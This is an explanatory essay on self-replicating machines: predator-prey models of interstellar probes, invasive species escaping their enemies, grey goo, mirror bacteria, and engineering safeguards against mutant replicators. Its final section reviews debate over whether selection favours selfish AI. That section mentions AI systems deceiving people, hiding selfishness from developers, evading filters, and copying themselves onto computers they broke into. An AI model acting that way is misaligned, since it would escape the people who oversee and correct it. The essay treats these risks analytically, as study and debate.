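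Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, applied these equations to a network of stars in the part of the galaxy thought suitable for life. Both kinds of probe could travel between stars. He also replaced *αx* with *αx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is the number of prey that one star can support, so that the prey stop increasing at that number.

Suppose, for example, that *γ*/*δ* is 1 and *K* is 20, both in thousands of probes. Predators then cut the original probes from 20,000 per star to 1,000, or 5 per cent of their former number. The predators are also probes, and their number at balance is (*α*/*β*)(1 − 1/20), which is 95 per cent of what it would be if the stars could support unlimited prey. Forgan varied how the populations grew and how readily they moved between stars. The populations typically settled into a balance, both at single stars and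 across the network, and the prey sometimes outnumbered the predators. He concluded that predation leaves too many probes to explain why we see none.

A thousand probes around one star might still be easy to overlook. Chyba and Hand report Robert Freitas's 1985 estimate that more than 99.999 per cent of the space in which objects orbit the Sun was still unsearched for probes smaller than 10 metres, and they thought that 20 more years of exploration had not changed this much. But if 1,000 small probes could escape notice, 20,000 probably could too, in which case predators are not needed to resolve the paradox.

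The outcome also depends on the chosen values, as Chyba and Hand had warned. If the predators in the example caught prey 1,000 times as readily, at the same conversion efficiency, both *β* and *δ* would be 1,000 times as large. The balance would then fall to one original probe per star, and the number of predators would also fall about a thousandfold. By the same formulas, a sufficiently deadly predator could make all probes rare. Forgan found many stable outcomes with plenty of prey, but did not show that every outcome has them.

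At such low numbers the equations become unreliable. In them, a population can shrink to a tiny fraction of one individual and then recover, whereas a real population would be extinct. Ecologists call this the "attofox" problem, after a billionth of a billionth of a fox. Bansho and colleagues' RNA hosts and parasites recovered from such a crash only when the population was divided among droplets. Probes spread across separate stars might be protected in a similar way, because probes from neighbouring stars could reseed an empty one.

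### Predators that can also mine

Forgan's predators live only on other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unlikely. A mutated probe would descend from machines built to mine raw material, and a mutation that made it attack its relatives would probably not also stop it from mining. They therefore gave the predators a second source of growth, at rate *A*, and let a fraction *B* of the original probes turn into predators in each unit of time:

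d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*.

Their illustration uses *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.2, *δ* = 0.1, *A* = 0.95 and *B* = 0.01, in arbitrary units. The original probes then grow at a rate of 0.99 − 0.5*y*, where *y* is the number of predators. This rate is 0.49 with one predator, zero when *y* is 1.98, and about −4 with 10 predators.

Once the number of predators exceeds 1.98, it never falls back below that threshold. Even with no original probes left to eat, the predators grow at *A* − *γ* = 0.75, doubling every 0.92 units of time. A single predator's descendants pass the threshold in less than one unit, and from then on the original probes can only decline. The total number of probes still grows exponentially, but somewhat more slowly than it would without predators, when the original probes would double every 0.69 units. If the raw material ran short,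 the predators would level off instead of disappearing.

The result depends on whether *A* is greater than *γ*, that is, whether a predator can sustain itself on raw material alone. If *A* is zero and the other values stay the same, the two kinds coexist, with an equilibrium at about 1.9 original probes and 1.98 predators, close to the 2 and 2 of the plain equations. Chen and colleagues conclude that predation explains the missing probes even less well than Forgan had thought, because the mutants take over the galaxy themselves. They expect new predators to replace the old ones repeatedly.

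In the same equations, the predators take over even if they gain nothing from their victims. With *δ* set to zero, they still grow at 0.75 and pass 1.98, and the original probes still die out. Such killing would be interference, not predation, by the definitions used here. It lets a slower copier replace a faster one, which the slower copier could not do by mining alone.

The illustration uses a very high attack rate, with each predator catching half of all the prey in one unit of time. A lower rate only delays the outcome. If *β* were 0.0005, the threshold would be 1,980 predators, which a population starting from one predator and growing at 0.75 would reach in about 10 units. Limited raw material could change the outcome more. The two kinds would then compete for it, and in Holt and Polis's models of competitors that also eat each other, the winner can depend on which kind was there first.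 Chen and colleagues left the limit on raw material out of their analysis because they assumed it was very large.

The takeover would fit only part of the claim that replicators evolve to consume one another. The winners would descend from predators and might still attack any unmutated probe they met, but once those probes were gone, the winners would live by mining, much as their ancestors had.

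### Replies since 2025

Recent writers mostly treat the question as settled. Ellery argued in 2025 that even if probes split into predators and prey, the equations predict population cycles, not extinction, so the Fermi paradox remains. This is true of the basic equations. In Chen and colleagues' version, the original probes die out but other probes survive, which also supports Ellery's conclusion.

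Kipping points out that Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build probes to hunt other probes, as Stull had in 1979. Kipping dismisses the idea by citing Forgan, but Forgan's predators breed by eating prey, and designed hunters need not. In Chen and colleagues' equations, a constant number of hunters just above the threshold would drive the original probes to extinction without being numerous. The hunters would have to stay at that number for billions of years, and any copy that ignored the limit would multiply faster than the rest.

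Kipping's own calculation leaves out predation. It covers the whole universe and assumes that a galaxy is permanently changed once self-spreading machines, or anything similar, have filled it. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and the first could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now even if such machines arose only about once per million galaxies. The assumption of permanence fits Chen and colleagues' predators, which replace the probes they kill, but would not fit predators that ate everything and then starved.

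Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, answers Sagan and Newman differently. Civilisations run with the help of AI would see uncontrolled copying as a serious risk, so they would copy probes slowly, in a way they could check, and keep the ability to shut down any probe. Ivliev suggests that a civilisation might send single probes to about 10,000 nearby stars, and that each successful one might produce two or three more from local material. This growth could reach a billion probes within a few million years. Ivliev calls it bounded, but Ellery's 424 billion probes also come from each probe making two copies. If the number of probes doubled or tripled each generation, 10,000 would become a billion in only 11 to 17 generations.

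### Would a predator evolve at all?

Both models assume that predators exist. Forgan includes them from the beginning, while Chen and colleagues let 1 per cent of the original probes turn into predators in each unit of time, a value they chose for illustration. The models therefore describe what predators would do once they arose, but give no evidence that they would arise.

Ellery argued in 2022 that probes would not have enough time to evolve to prey on each other, because they could fill the galaxy in 24 generations. But that count assumes that every copy finds an unvisited star, however far away. Ellery also assumes that each journey lasts 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, which covers 10 light years. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would take 10,000 of these journeys in a row, with a round of copying at each stop. Probes could also keep evolving after the galaxy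 is full if they go on replacing worn-out ones.

A probe might need only a small change to become a predator. Chen and colleagues suppose that probes would recognise one another as kin and leave each other alone until a copying error broke this recognition. A mining probe already carries tools for taking material apart, so losing this recognition could make it a predator, much as an RNA becomes a parasite by losing a gene. Bacteria that digest dead matter may likewise already have the means to digest prey. If so, a predatory probe would need almost no extra equipment, and other probes, being made of refined parts, might be a richer source of material than an asteroid. Others doubt that predators would become established, either because engineers could make copying accurate enough to prevent such an error or because, as Axel Kowald has argued, errors would build up until the probes stopped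 working.

Whether the change would spread depends on how many rivals are within reach, because an attacker gains in proportion to their number. If each star holds one probe that builds a few copies and sends them away, an attacker would have almost no prey. Ellery expects probes to behave this way because a star's asteroids hold far more material than a probe needs to copy itself. With so much material available, attacking another working machine would add little growth.

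Sagan and Newman instead imagined probes that copy themselves until the material runs out. Probes would then be plentiful and raw material scarce, the conditions in which Oparin thought the first organisms began to eat one another. Selection would push Ellery's restrained probes towards this unrestrained copying, because a probe that kept copying after its star was occupied would leave more descendants there than one that stopped.

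## What happens to a replicator that has no natural enemies?

Self-replicating probes would enter a galaxy where nothing had evolved to eat them. Organisms that people carry to a new continent are in a similar but milder situation, because they leave behind many of their natural enemies, the predators, parasites and diseases that limit a population.

Suppose that a plant would spread by 30 per cent a year if nothing attacked it, but insects and fungi destroy as much as it adds, so its numbers stay level. If some of its seeds reach a country without those insects and fungi, the new population doubles about every 2.6 years and grows a thousandfold in about 26 years. Eventually a shortage of light, water or room stops the growth, so the population becomes larger without its enemies but is still limited. The size of the increase depends on how far below that limit the enemies had kept the population.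 In the earlier example of probes and their predators, removing the predators would allow a twentyfold increase. Enemies can also preserve variety, as Ray's parasites did among Tierran programs.

### Enemy release

Enemy release is the idea that introduced species become pests partly because they have escaped their enemies. There is good evidence for the escape itself. *Introduced species and their missing parasites* (Torchin, Lafferty and Dobson, 2003) compared the parasites of 26 animal species, from molluscs to mammals, in their native and introduced ranges. Native populations had twice as many parasite species, and those parasites infected a larger share of the animals. Some parasites never make the journey or die out soon after it. Others need a second host species that the new range lacks, and local parasites may not be able to adapt to the newcomer.

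Escaping its enemies helps a species only if they were holding it back in its native range. Enemies seem to have weak effects on most land plants and stronger ones on marine organisms and freshwater plants, so a land plant may benefit little from losing many of its enemies.

Studies disagree about whether herbivores do less damage to plants outside their native range. Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, measured damage to 16 plant species in their native Europe and in Australia, where people introduced them. Herbivores did about seven times as much damage in Europe. Galmán, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory*, surveyed 616 native and 172 non-native populations of 504 plant species. Damage averaged about 5 per cent in native plants and in invasive non-native ones, and 6 per cent in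 other non-native plants. Xirocostas and colleagues compared each species with itself in two places, while Galmán and colleagues mostly compared different species. A plant could be damaged much less than it was at home and still be damaged as much as its new neighbours. But Galmán and colleagues also compared ten species in their native and introduced ranges and again found no difference, so the choice of species and places probably matters too.

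Release from enemies may also fade with time. In *Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants*, the ecologist Christine Hawkes pooled earlier studies and found that herbivore damage increases until about 150 years after a plant's introduction, then matches the level in its native range. Xirocostas and colleagues, however, found no link between release and time since introduction.

The best evidence on timing comes from *Non‐Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness* (Schulte, Wahl and Staude, 2025), which used a European database of 127,000 links between plants and the small organisms that live in or on their tissues, such as leaf miners and fungi. It found that native woody plants support about six such species on average and non-native woody plants about two. It estimates that non-native plants catch up after about 180 years if they are woody and 306 years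 if they are not. A plant's range in Europe predicted its number of consumers better than its time there did, probably because more potential consumers encounter a widespread plant. The consumers on widespread non-native plants were less specialised, feeding on about 30 plant species on average, compared with 12 to 15 for those on native plants. The study counted consumer species and did not measure how much harm they do.

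The newcomer can also change. Wild parsnip's chemical defences weakened after people introduced it to a new range, and strengthened again when its specialist enemy, the parsnip webworm, arrived there. The weakening fits Koonin and colleagues' argument that a population tends to lose defences it does not need.

Even when enemies return, they may not stop the newcomer. In *When the novelty wears off*, Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025) argue that fast-growing invaders can feed large numbers of unspecialised enemies, which then attack native plants too. Suppose an invader grows at a rate of 0.3 a year without enemies and a native plant at 0.1, and the same insects attack both equally. The insects multiply on the invader until they destroy 0.3 of it a year, which stops its growth. The native plant also loses 0.3 a year but grows by only 0.1, so it declines even though the two plants do not compete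 for anything. In Dickie and colleagues' model, which also limits the number of plants, such an invader greatly reduces a native plant that could live with the enemies before the invader arrived. A replicator that copies itself quickly enough can therefore benefit from enemies that also attack its rivals.

### How long does a new consumer take to appear?

Introduced plants regain enemies within centuries because suitable consumers already exist and only have to arrive or switch hosts. A replicator made of unfamiliar materials might have no consumers until one evolved. Two cases in bacteria give some idea of how long that takes, although the new food in both was a simple chemical, which cannot evolve defences.

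Commercial production of nylon began in the late 1930s. In 1975 a Japanese team described bacteria from a nylon factory's waste water that could live on by-products of nylon manufacture. The ability therefore probably evolved within about 40 years. Later studies suggest that one of the enzymes responsible evolved from an existing enzyme through a few mutations.

The second case comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, all descended from the same strain. They live in a liquid with a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After some 31,500 generations, or at least 13 years, one population began to live on citrate. When Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published this in 2008, none of the other 11 had done so. They also restarted evolution from frozen samples. No citrate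 users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, but some evolved from later samples of the successful population, which suggests that earlier mutations had made the change more likely. In 2016, however, another group obtained citrate users within 100 generations by giving the bacteria little else to live on, so the waiting time depends heavily on how strongly selection favours the new food.

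Exponential growth can be much faster than this. If a replicator weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and doubles once a day without limit, its descendants weigh about 2 kilograms after 51 days and 5 × 10^15 kilograms after 102 days. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses the second figure as the mass of all life on Earth. A consumer of the same size that doubles twice a day gains one doubling a day on the replicators, so to catch up by day 102 it must appear by about day 51, when they still weigh about 2 kilograms in total.

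Real replicators would grow more slowly, because food runs out locally and reaching new places takes time. Potential consumers would also have far more chances to evolve than Lenski's bacteria did. The population that evolved to use citrate had produced perhaps 2 trillion cells by then, whereas Freitas cites an estimate of 5 × 10^30 bacteria on Earth. If only one in a billion of those met the replicator, they would still outnumber the cells that Lenski's population had produced by about two billion to one. The laboratory waiting times may therefore overestimate how long a change that needs only a few mutations would take. They are a poor guide to changes that need many new parts, such as engulfing prey, which may have taken more than a billion years to evolve.

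### Grey goo

In a 1972 lecture quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the following century. He expected the machines to remain under human control and to be able to build cities or raise chickens. He thought they could relieve humanity's economic difficulties, but that if people used them unwisely they offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

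The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the best-known warning in *Engines of Creation* (1986), about molecule-sized machines that could build many things, including copies of themselves. Artificial "plants" with no natural enemies might outcompete real ones and crowd the world with "inedible foliage". Tough artificial "bacteria" might instead eat almost anything and reduce the living world to dust within days. This second possibility, in which one replicator preys on all the others, became known as the grey goo problem.

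Freitas estimated how fast the second kind could work. The smallest plausible machine might copy itself in about 100 seconds, which in theory would let its descendants consume all life within hours. But building them would release heat. At 100 million joules per kilogram, the last doubling would release about 5 × 10^23 joules, about as much as the Earth receives from the Sun in a month.

If the last doubling took 20 months, the waste heat would add about 5 per cent to the heat from sunlight. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, so that temperature would have to rise by a little over 1 per cent, or about 4°C, to shed the extra heat. If the last doubling took only two weeks, the surface would approach the boiling point of water. Freitas concluded that fast replicators could be detected by their heat and slow ones would leave time to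 respond. Because plants regrow, replicators that destroyed less than about 0.4 per cent of living matter a year might also never outpace the regrowth.

The conclusion depends on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler had argued that a process could in theory use a thousandth of that, and at that efficiency the last doubling could take less than 20 minutes without boiling the water. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Peter McCluskey objected that replicators could destroy living things without converting them completely. If they turned a tenth of the material they took into copies and stored the rest, they could spread about ten times as fast as the heat calculation implies. Freitas's limit therefore holds better for complete conversion than for serious damage.

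Drexler later played down the danger. In a 2004 paper, which Freitas and Merkle quote, he argued that factories could use molecular machines without any of those machines copying themselves independently. People could build free-living replicators only "with great difficulty and little incentive", and he thought weapons were a greater concern. With Chris Phoenix, he still called for a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine. The engineer Alex Ellery considers the fear exaggerated but thinks designers must still deal with it (Ellery, 2022, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*).

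### Mirror bacteria

A more recent warning concerns a hypothetical organism, the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Some of them, including Kate Adamala, had hoped to create mirror cells. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium or fail to detect it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not multiply inside it, and an amoeba that swallowed it might be unable to digest it. If so, the conversion efficiency in the invasion condition for predators would be close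 to zero. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans, and they recommended against creating such an organism without strong evidence that it would be safe.

An introduced plant leaves its enemies behind, but unspecialised consumers can switch to it because it is made of the same kinds of molecule as its new neighbours. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror-image molecules, so their consumers would need new or altered enzymes, as the nylon-eating bacteria did.

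Sceptics point out that a mirror bacterium would have trouble eating too, because most natural food has the wrong handedness for it. The scientists who issued the warning replied that some common nutrients have no handedness. Consumers might also not have to evolve the ability to digest mirror bacteria from nothing, since ordinary bacteria build some right-handed amino acids into their cell walls and many microbes have enzymes that handle them. Nobody can measure how much difference this would make, because mirror organisms are still strictly hypothetical, as *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) notes.

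Scientists disagree less about the mirror organism itself than about the research that might lead to it. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are pressing for a ban, or at least heavy restrictions, on work towards mirror organisms. Some chemists fear that rules against mirror organisms would hinder research on mirror-image molecules, which could make useful medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly.

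Governments have only begun to restrict research on mirror life. A White House policy of 2026 bars federal funding for seven kinds of high-risk biological research, including mirror life. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal money and eligibility for new life-science grants for up to five years, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Rules for privately funded work would need approval from Congress. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, and scientists disagreed about whether one should. There is probably still time to decide, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to 30 years.

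### Replicators that hunt replicators

If a replicator had no natural enemies, people might try to supply some. They already control introduced weeds by releasing insects or diseases that attack the weeds in their native range. Sagan and Newman suggested a similar approach in space, using probes built to hunt other probes.

Freitas preferred defenders that could not copy themselves. People could build them in advance, and disabling a machine usually takes less time and energy than building one. Suppose a replicator needs 100 seconds to copy itself and a defender needs 10 seconds to find and disable one. Each defender can remove ten replicators in the time they take to double, so a million defenders can hold back ten million replicators. If 20 million replicators exist when the defenders arrive, they make another 20 million in the first 100 seconds while the defenders remove only ten million,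 and the defence fails. A fixed number of defenders therefore works only if people detect the replicators early.

Defenders that copied themselves could multiply along with the threat. But if they lived only on their targets, the Lotka-Volterra equations suggest that the defenders would not eliminate them completely. If the defenders could also live on something else, they would not need the targets, and variants that attacked other things would have an advantage once the targets ran out.

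The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that a defensive shield might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He later called the shield idea "outlandishly dangerous", and Freitas and Merkle replied that blocking work on defences would only leave people unprotected against those who built replicators anyway. Defence might also produce too much heat. In a mailing-list exchange of January 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that defenders might set fire to the leaf they were protecting, while attackers could release as much heat as they liked. Another participant replied that it was much too early for such calculations. Freitas had expected defence to produce relatively little heat, because disabling a replicator should take much less energy than the replicator needs to copy itself.

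Viruses provide evidence that defenders evolve. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control introduced rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. The virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues found that less deadly strains became the most common within a few years, because rabbits that survived longer passed on more of the virus. The rabbits also evolved resistance. Evolution weakened this defence, but the virus still greatly reduced rabbit numbers.

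A replicator released to control one species can also start killing another. The myxoma virus spread through Europe after a French doctor released it on his estate in 1952 to kill rabbits. In 2018, a new form that had picked up DNA from a related virus began killing hares in Spain, which the virus had seldom harmed before.

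## Can engineered replicators be kept from evolving into exploiters?

The myxoma virus evolved because its copies varied and nobody controlled which of them spread. The designers of an artificial replicator could try to prevent both the variation and the uncontrolled spread. If every copy were identical to its parent, the population could grow, but there would be no differences for natural selection to act on. If people decided which copies to make, a variant could not spread merely by being good at copying itself. Engineers have proposed both kinds of safeguard for physical machines, while the debate about AI systems has mostly been about who controls the copying.

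### Machines that tolerate no changes

In a 1989 paper, Drexler argued that a self-copying machine need not be able to evolve. According to his summary, quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, a system can evolve only if it keeps working, and stays competitive, after each of many small, uncoordinated changes. Organisms have to meet this condition, but machines generally don't, because an engineer can change many parts of a design at once without building working intermediate versions.

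Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a short comment on Drexler's paper, uses the example of replacing quarter-inch pipe with half-inch pipe, which also requires larger fittings, valves and supports, perhaps ten changes in all. If each change occurs in one copy in a million and none is useful without the others, all ten occur together in one copy in 10^60. Putting a probe at every star in the galaxy would take only about 10^11 copies.

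The comment's main point, however, is the objection that evolution acts on the machine's stored description, not on its body. If the description states the pipe size once and every part refers to that number, a single error widens all the parts together. If that error occurred in one copy in a million, about 100,000 of the 10^11 probes would have the wider pipes.

How engineers write the description therefore matters. Von Neumann, who wanted his machines to evolve, preferred a list of building steps to a list of parts and positions. A mutation in an early step can reshape the whole machine, while one in a late step makes a fine adjustment. Freitas and Merkle infer that a designer who wants to prevent evolution should list parts and positions instead. Work on software also gives Drexler some support. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) cites work in Avida indicating that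 a program can copy itself but be unable to evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying.

One reader of Futurismic's article complained that such arguments count a machine as working only if it does its job perfectly, whereas an organism just has to survive and reproduce. Evolution depends on the lower standard, so a clumsy machine that still copies itself is a viable mutant.

Drexler's argument also applies less well to exploiters than to new abilities, because exploiters can arise by losing something. The short Qβ RNA lost a gene, and Chen and colleagues' probes attack their relatives after losing the ability to recognise them. Neither change needs ten coordinated steps. A machine could often copy itself without the part that restrains it, so a brittle machine might fail when an error alters its motors but keep copying itself when an error removes its restraint. Designers could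 avoid this only by making copying depend on the restraint.

### Accurate copies

Another approach is to prevent errors in the description, or at least to stop faulty copies from multiplying. Tipler accepted that probes might mutate but thought engineers could make every mutant stillborn, and Wiley suggests a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from the whole description. If the number for a copy is wrong, construction stops.

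A machine's checksum is the engineering equivalent of Koonin and colleagues' parasite-proof molecule, which they expected to lose out to variants that check less. The checksum should reject such variants along with all others, unless the copying error that produces them also disables the check.

Wiley compares the risk of a runaway mutation with the risk of cancer. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. The cells of a human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, which is 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a tumour. Wiley concludes that even without careful engineering, the risk of a runaway mutation in the whole galaxy would be about a 100,000th of one person's risk of cancer. Since cancer causes about 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries, that would be roughly 3 in a million.

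The comparison assumes that probes copy themselves as reliably as cells divide, and it counts only the copies needed to reach each star once. If the probes then replaced themselves every 1,000 years, they would match the body's 10,000 trillion divisions after 100 million years, which is 1 per cent of the galaxy's age. A tumour also normally dies with its host, but a mutant probe has no host to die with.

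Ellery and Eiben examined how accurate copying could become in self-copying machines for the Moon. The simplest form of error correction stores three copies of the machine's description and takes a majority vote on every bit. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at a given bit, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 3 in a trillion. More efficient codes do the same job with less memory. Cells use similar methods. The enzymes that copy DNA go back and replace mismatched letters, and *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that survives extreme radiation, keeps four to ten copies of its genome.

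Ellery and Eiben describe an error rate of one bit in a billion as routine for space systems and one in 10^15 as desirable. If a machine's description is a billion bits long, the average copy made at the routine rate contains one error, and only 37 per cent of copies are perfect. At the desirable rate, one copy in a million contains an error, so 100 billion probes would include about 100,000 mutants.

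Reducing errors further takes few extra resources, because the error rate falls exponentially with the number of layers of checking, while the resources needed rise only linearly. If each additional layer cut errors tenfold, six more would reduce the expected number of mutants among the probes from 100,000 to 0.1. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but a fault in the checking hardware could make all of them fail at once.

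Ellery and Eiben still consider some divergence inevitable in a growing population and acknowledge that error correction may slow evolution without halting it. They are even more doubtful about letting machines evolve under guidance, arguing that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives "an illusion of control".

### Faults the description does not record

A perfect copy of the description does not guarantee a perfect copy of the machine. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's example of a robot arm whose construction error might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, even though the blueprint has not changed. Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change to DNA. Such a fault is heritable, so selection can act on it, and a checksum cannot detect it because the description is intact.

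The biologist Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that such faults would accumulate until probes stopped working. The argument starts from ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins. Because ribosomes are partly made of protein, they help build the next generation of ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses, but if they are accurate enough, the error rate stabilises, as it does in living cells. This limit on the accuracy of machinery resembles the error threshold, which applies to stored information.

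Kowald's toy model of probes assumes that each generation works 5 per cent less well than its parent and that copying stops when performance falls to 10 per cent of the original. Performance halves in about 14 generations and reaches the limit after 45. If stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. Their spread also slows, because worse machines take longer to build copies. The first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000.

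Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid this, but thinks nobody would want to. Greater accuracy requires more equipment and more checking time, and the builders would care most about results within their own lifetimes. This is the weakest part of the argument because, like Sagan and Newman's argument, it requires every civilisation to make the same choice.

Ellery replied in 2025 that error correction and a limit on the number of generations would prevent such a catastrophe, and that precise measurement and calibration could preserve manufacturing quality. Only the point about measurement answers Kowald, because his probes fail even though their software does not change. It is a good answer if the probes calibrate against a standard that does not come from the parent machine, such as the wavelength of a particular kind of light, because that standard is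 the same in every generation.

The toy model also leaves out selection, because every probe in it loses the same 5 per cent. If some lines lost less, they would copy themselves faster and for longer, and their descendants would make up most of the surviving probes. Evolution might then keep the probes from breaking down, but it would do so by acting on inherited faults, which designers would be trying to prevent.

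### Limits on the number of copies

Engineers could also accept some variation and limit how far any variant can spread. In 2022, Ellery proposed a copy counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of our chromosomes. These caps shorten each time a cell divides, and most human cells stop dividing after about 50 rounds. The counter would lose one unit at each round of copying, and the offspring would inherit the shortened counter. If every machine made two copies per generation, a limit of 13 generations would cap the population at 3^13, or about 1.6 million.

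Ellery considers the counter reliable if each machine makes one copy per generation, though reaching a similar population would then take 20 or 21 generations instead of 13. A machine that makes two copies needs a second counter to track them, and if that counter fails, the machine could go on copying without limit. Something similar happens in cancer, where 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours contain active telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the chromosome caps. Ellery suggests, as a last resort, a stored program that would disable any machine that made too many copies.

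A copy counter does not prevent variants from arising, and a variant whose counter has failed has a large advantage once the others have stopped copying. Suppose one such machine remains after 13 generations, when the counters of the 1.6 million others have run out. If it and its descendants each keep making two copies per generation, they will match the others in number after another 13 generations. A copy counter therefore works only if failures are very rare or people find the runaway line early.

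Ellery and Eiben would back up the accurate copying with dependence on materials that people control, such as salt from Earth, which is scarce on the Moon. A machine that ran out would stop production, whatever its program contained. This safeguard does not help with interstellar probes, which must find everything they need at their destination. On the Moon, cutting off the salt could give an advantage to variants that can take other machines apart, because the remaining supply would be inside those machines. Ellery and Eiben do not discuss this possibility, but they do note that an evolving population would waste a lot of material unless something scavenged the remains of failed machines. Equipment for scavenging dead machines might also work on live ones.

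Building every machine in a central factory would give people the most control, since no machine could multiply without the factory. Ellery and Eiben reject this as impractical because it would give up most of the benefit of self-replication.

### Does human choice tame selection?

Today's AI systems come close to that arrangement, because people mostly decide which ones to build, copy and discontinue. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that this will not prevent selection from producing selfish systems. He argued that the conditions for natural selection hold because there are many AI systems, they differ, and developers carry features of the successful ones into later versions. In his view, competition between companies and between armed forces will then favour systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power. A system can be selfish in this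 sense without intending to be. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors, and counts this as selfish because it reduces human control.

The victims in this argument are people, not other AI systems. A selfish system that relied on people to copy it would be closer to the parasitic machines Butler feared in 1872 than to a predator.

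In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, inherit their temperament and leave different numbers of offspring. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder. Hendrycks had set this distinction aside as having little theoretical importance in biology.

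Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because developers borrow ideas from one another and sometimes redesign systems from scratch. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if highly intelligent systems were to "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

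A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this would require the system to be selfish already, which is what needs explaining. For natural selection to produce such a system, each generation would have to be a little more selfish and deceptive than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring, because farmers select for traits like milk yield or fur colour, which do not affect whether they can control the animal, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could make control harder. No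 single group controls reproduction, either, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Later users may select for addictiveness or for evading filters even if the original company selected for obedience.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry argues that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. He adds that domestication has normally involved many breeders with different tastes, and that if criminals select AI systems for harmful traits, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions. Chess programs are a weak comparison because they act only on a board. It is fair to classify the harm from criminals that way, but the classification makes little difference to the victims.

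The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of AI agents and repeatedly picks one for a language model to rewrite. It tests each new version partly on writing code, the same skill used to improve the agents. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry argues that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents leave descendants.

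In July 2026, Müller and colleagues argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. Breeders can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task in a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but the system will fail about 1,000 times in a billion tasks. This is a strong objection to relying on selection by people, though it does not by itself imply that failures become more common over the generations.

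Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. Exact copies of a model also add no variation, which would have to come from changes that the copies keep and pass on, such as rewritten instructions, stored memories or further training. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels and colleagues are concerned that AI systems could evolve quickly because they could inherit improvements acquired during use and redesign themselves, without waiting for useful random errors.

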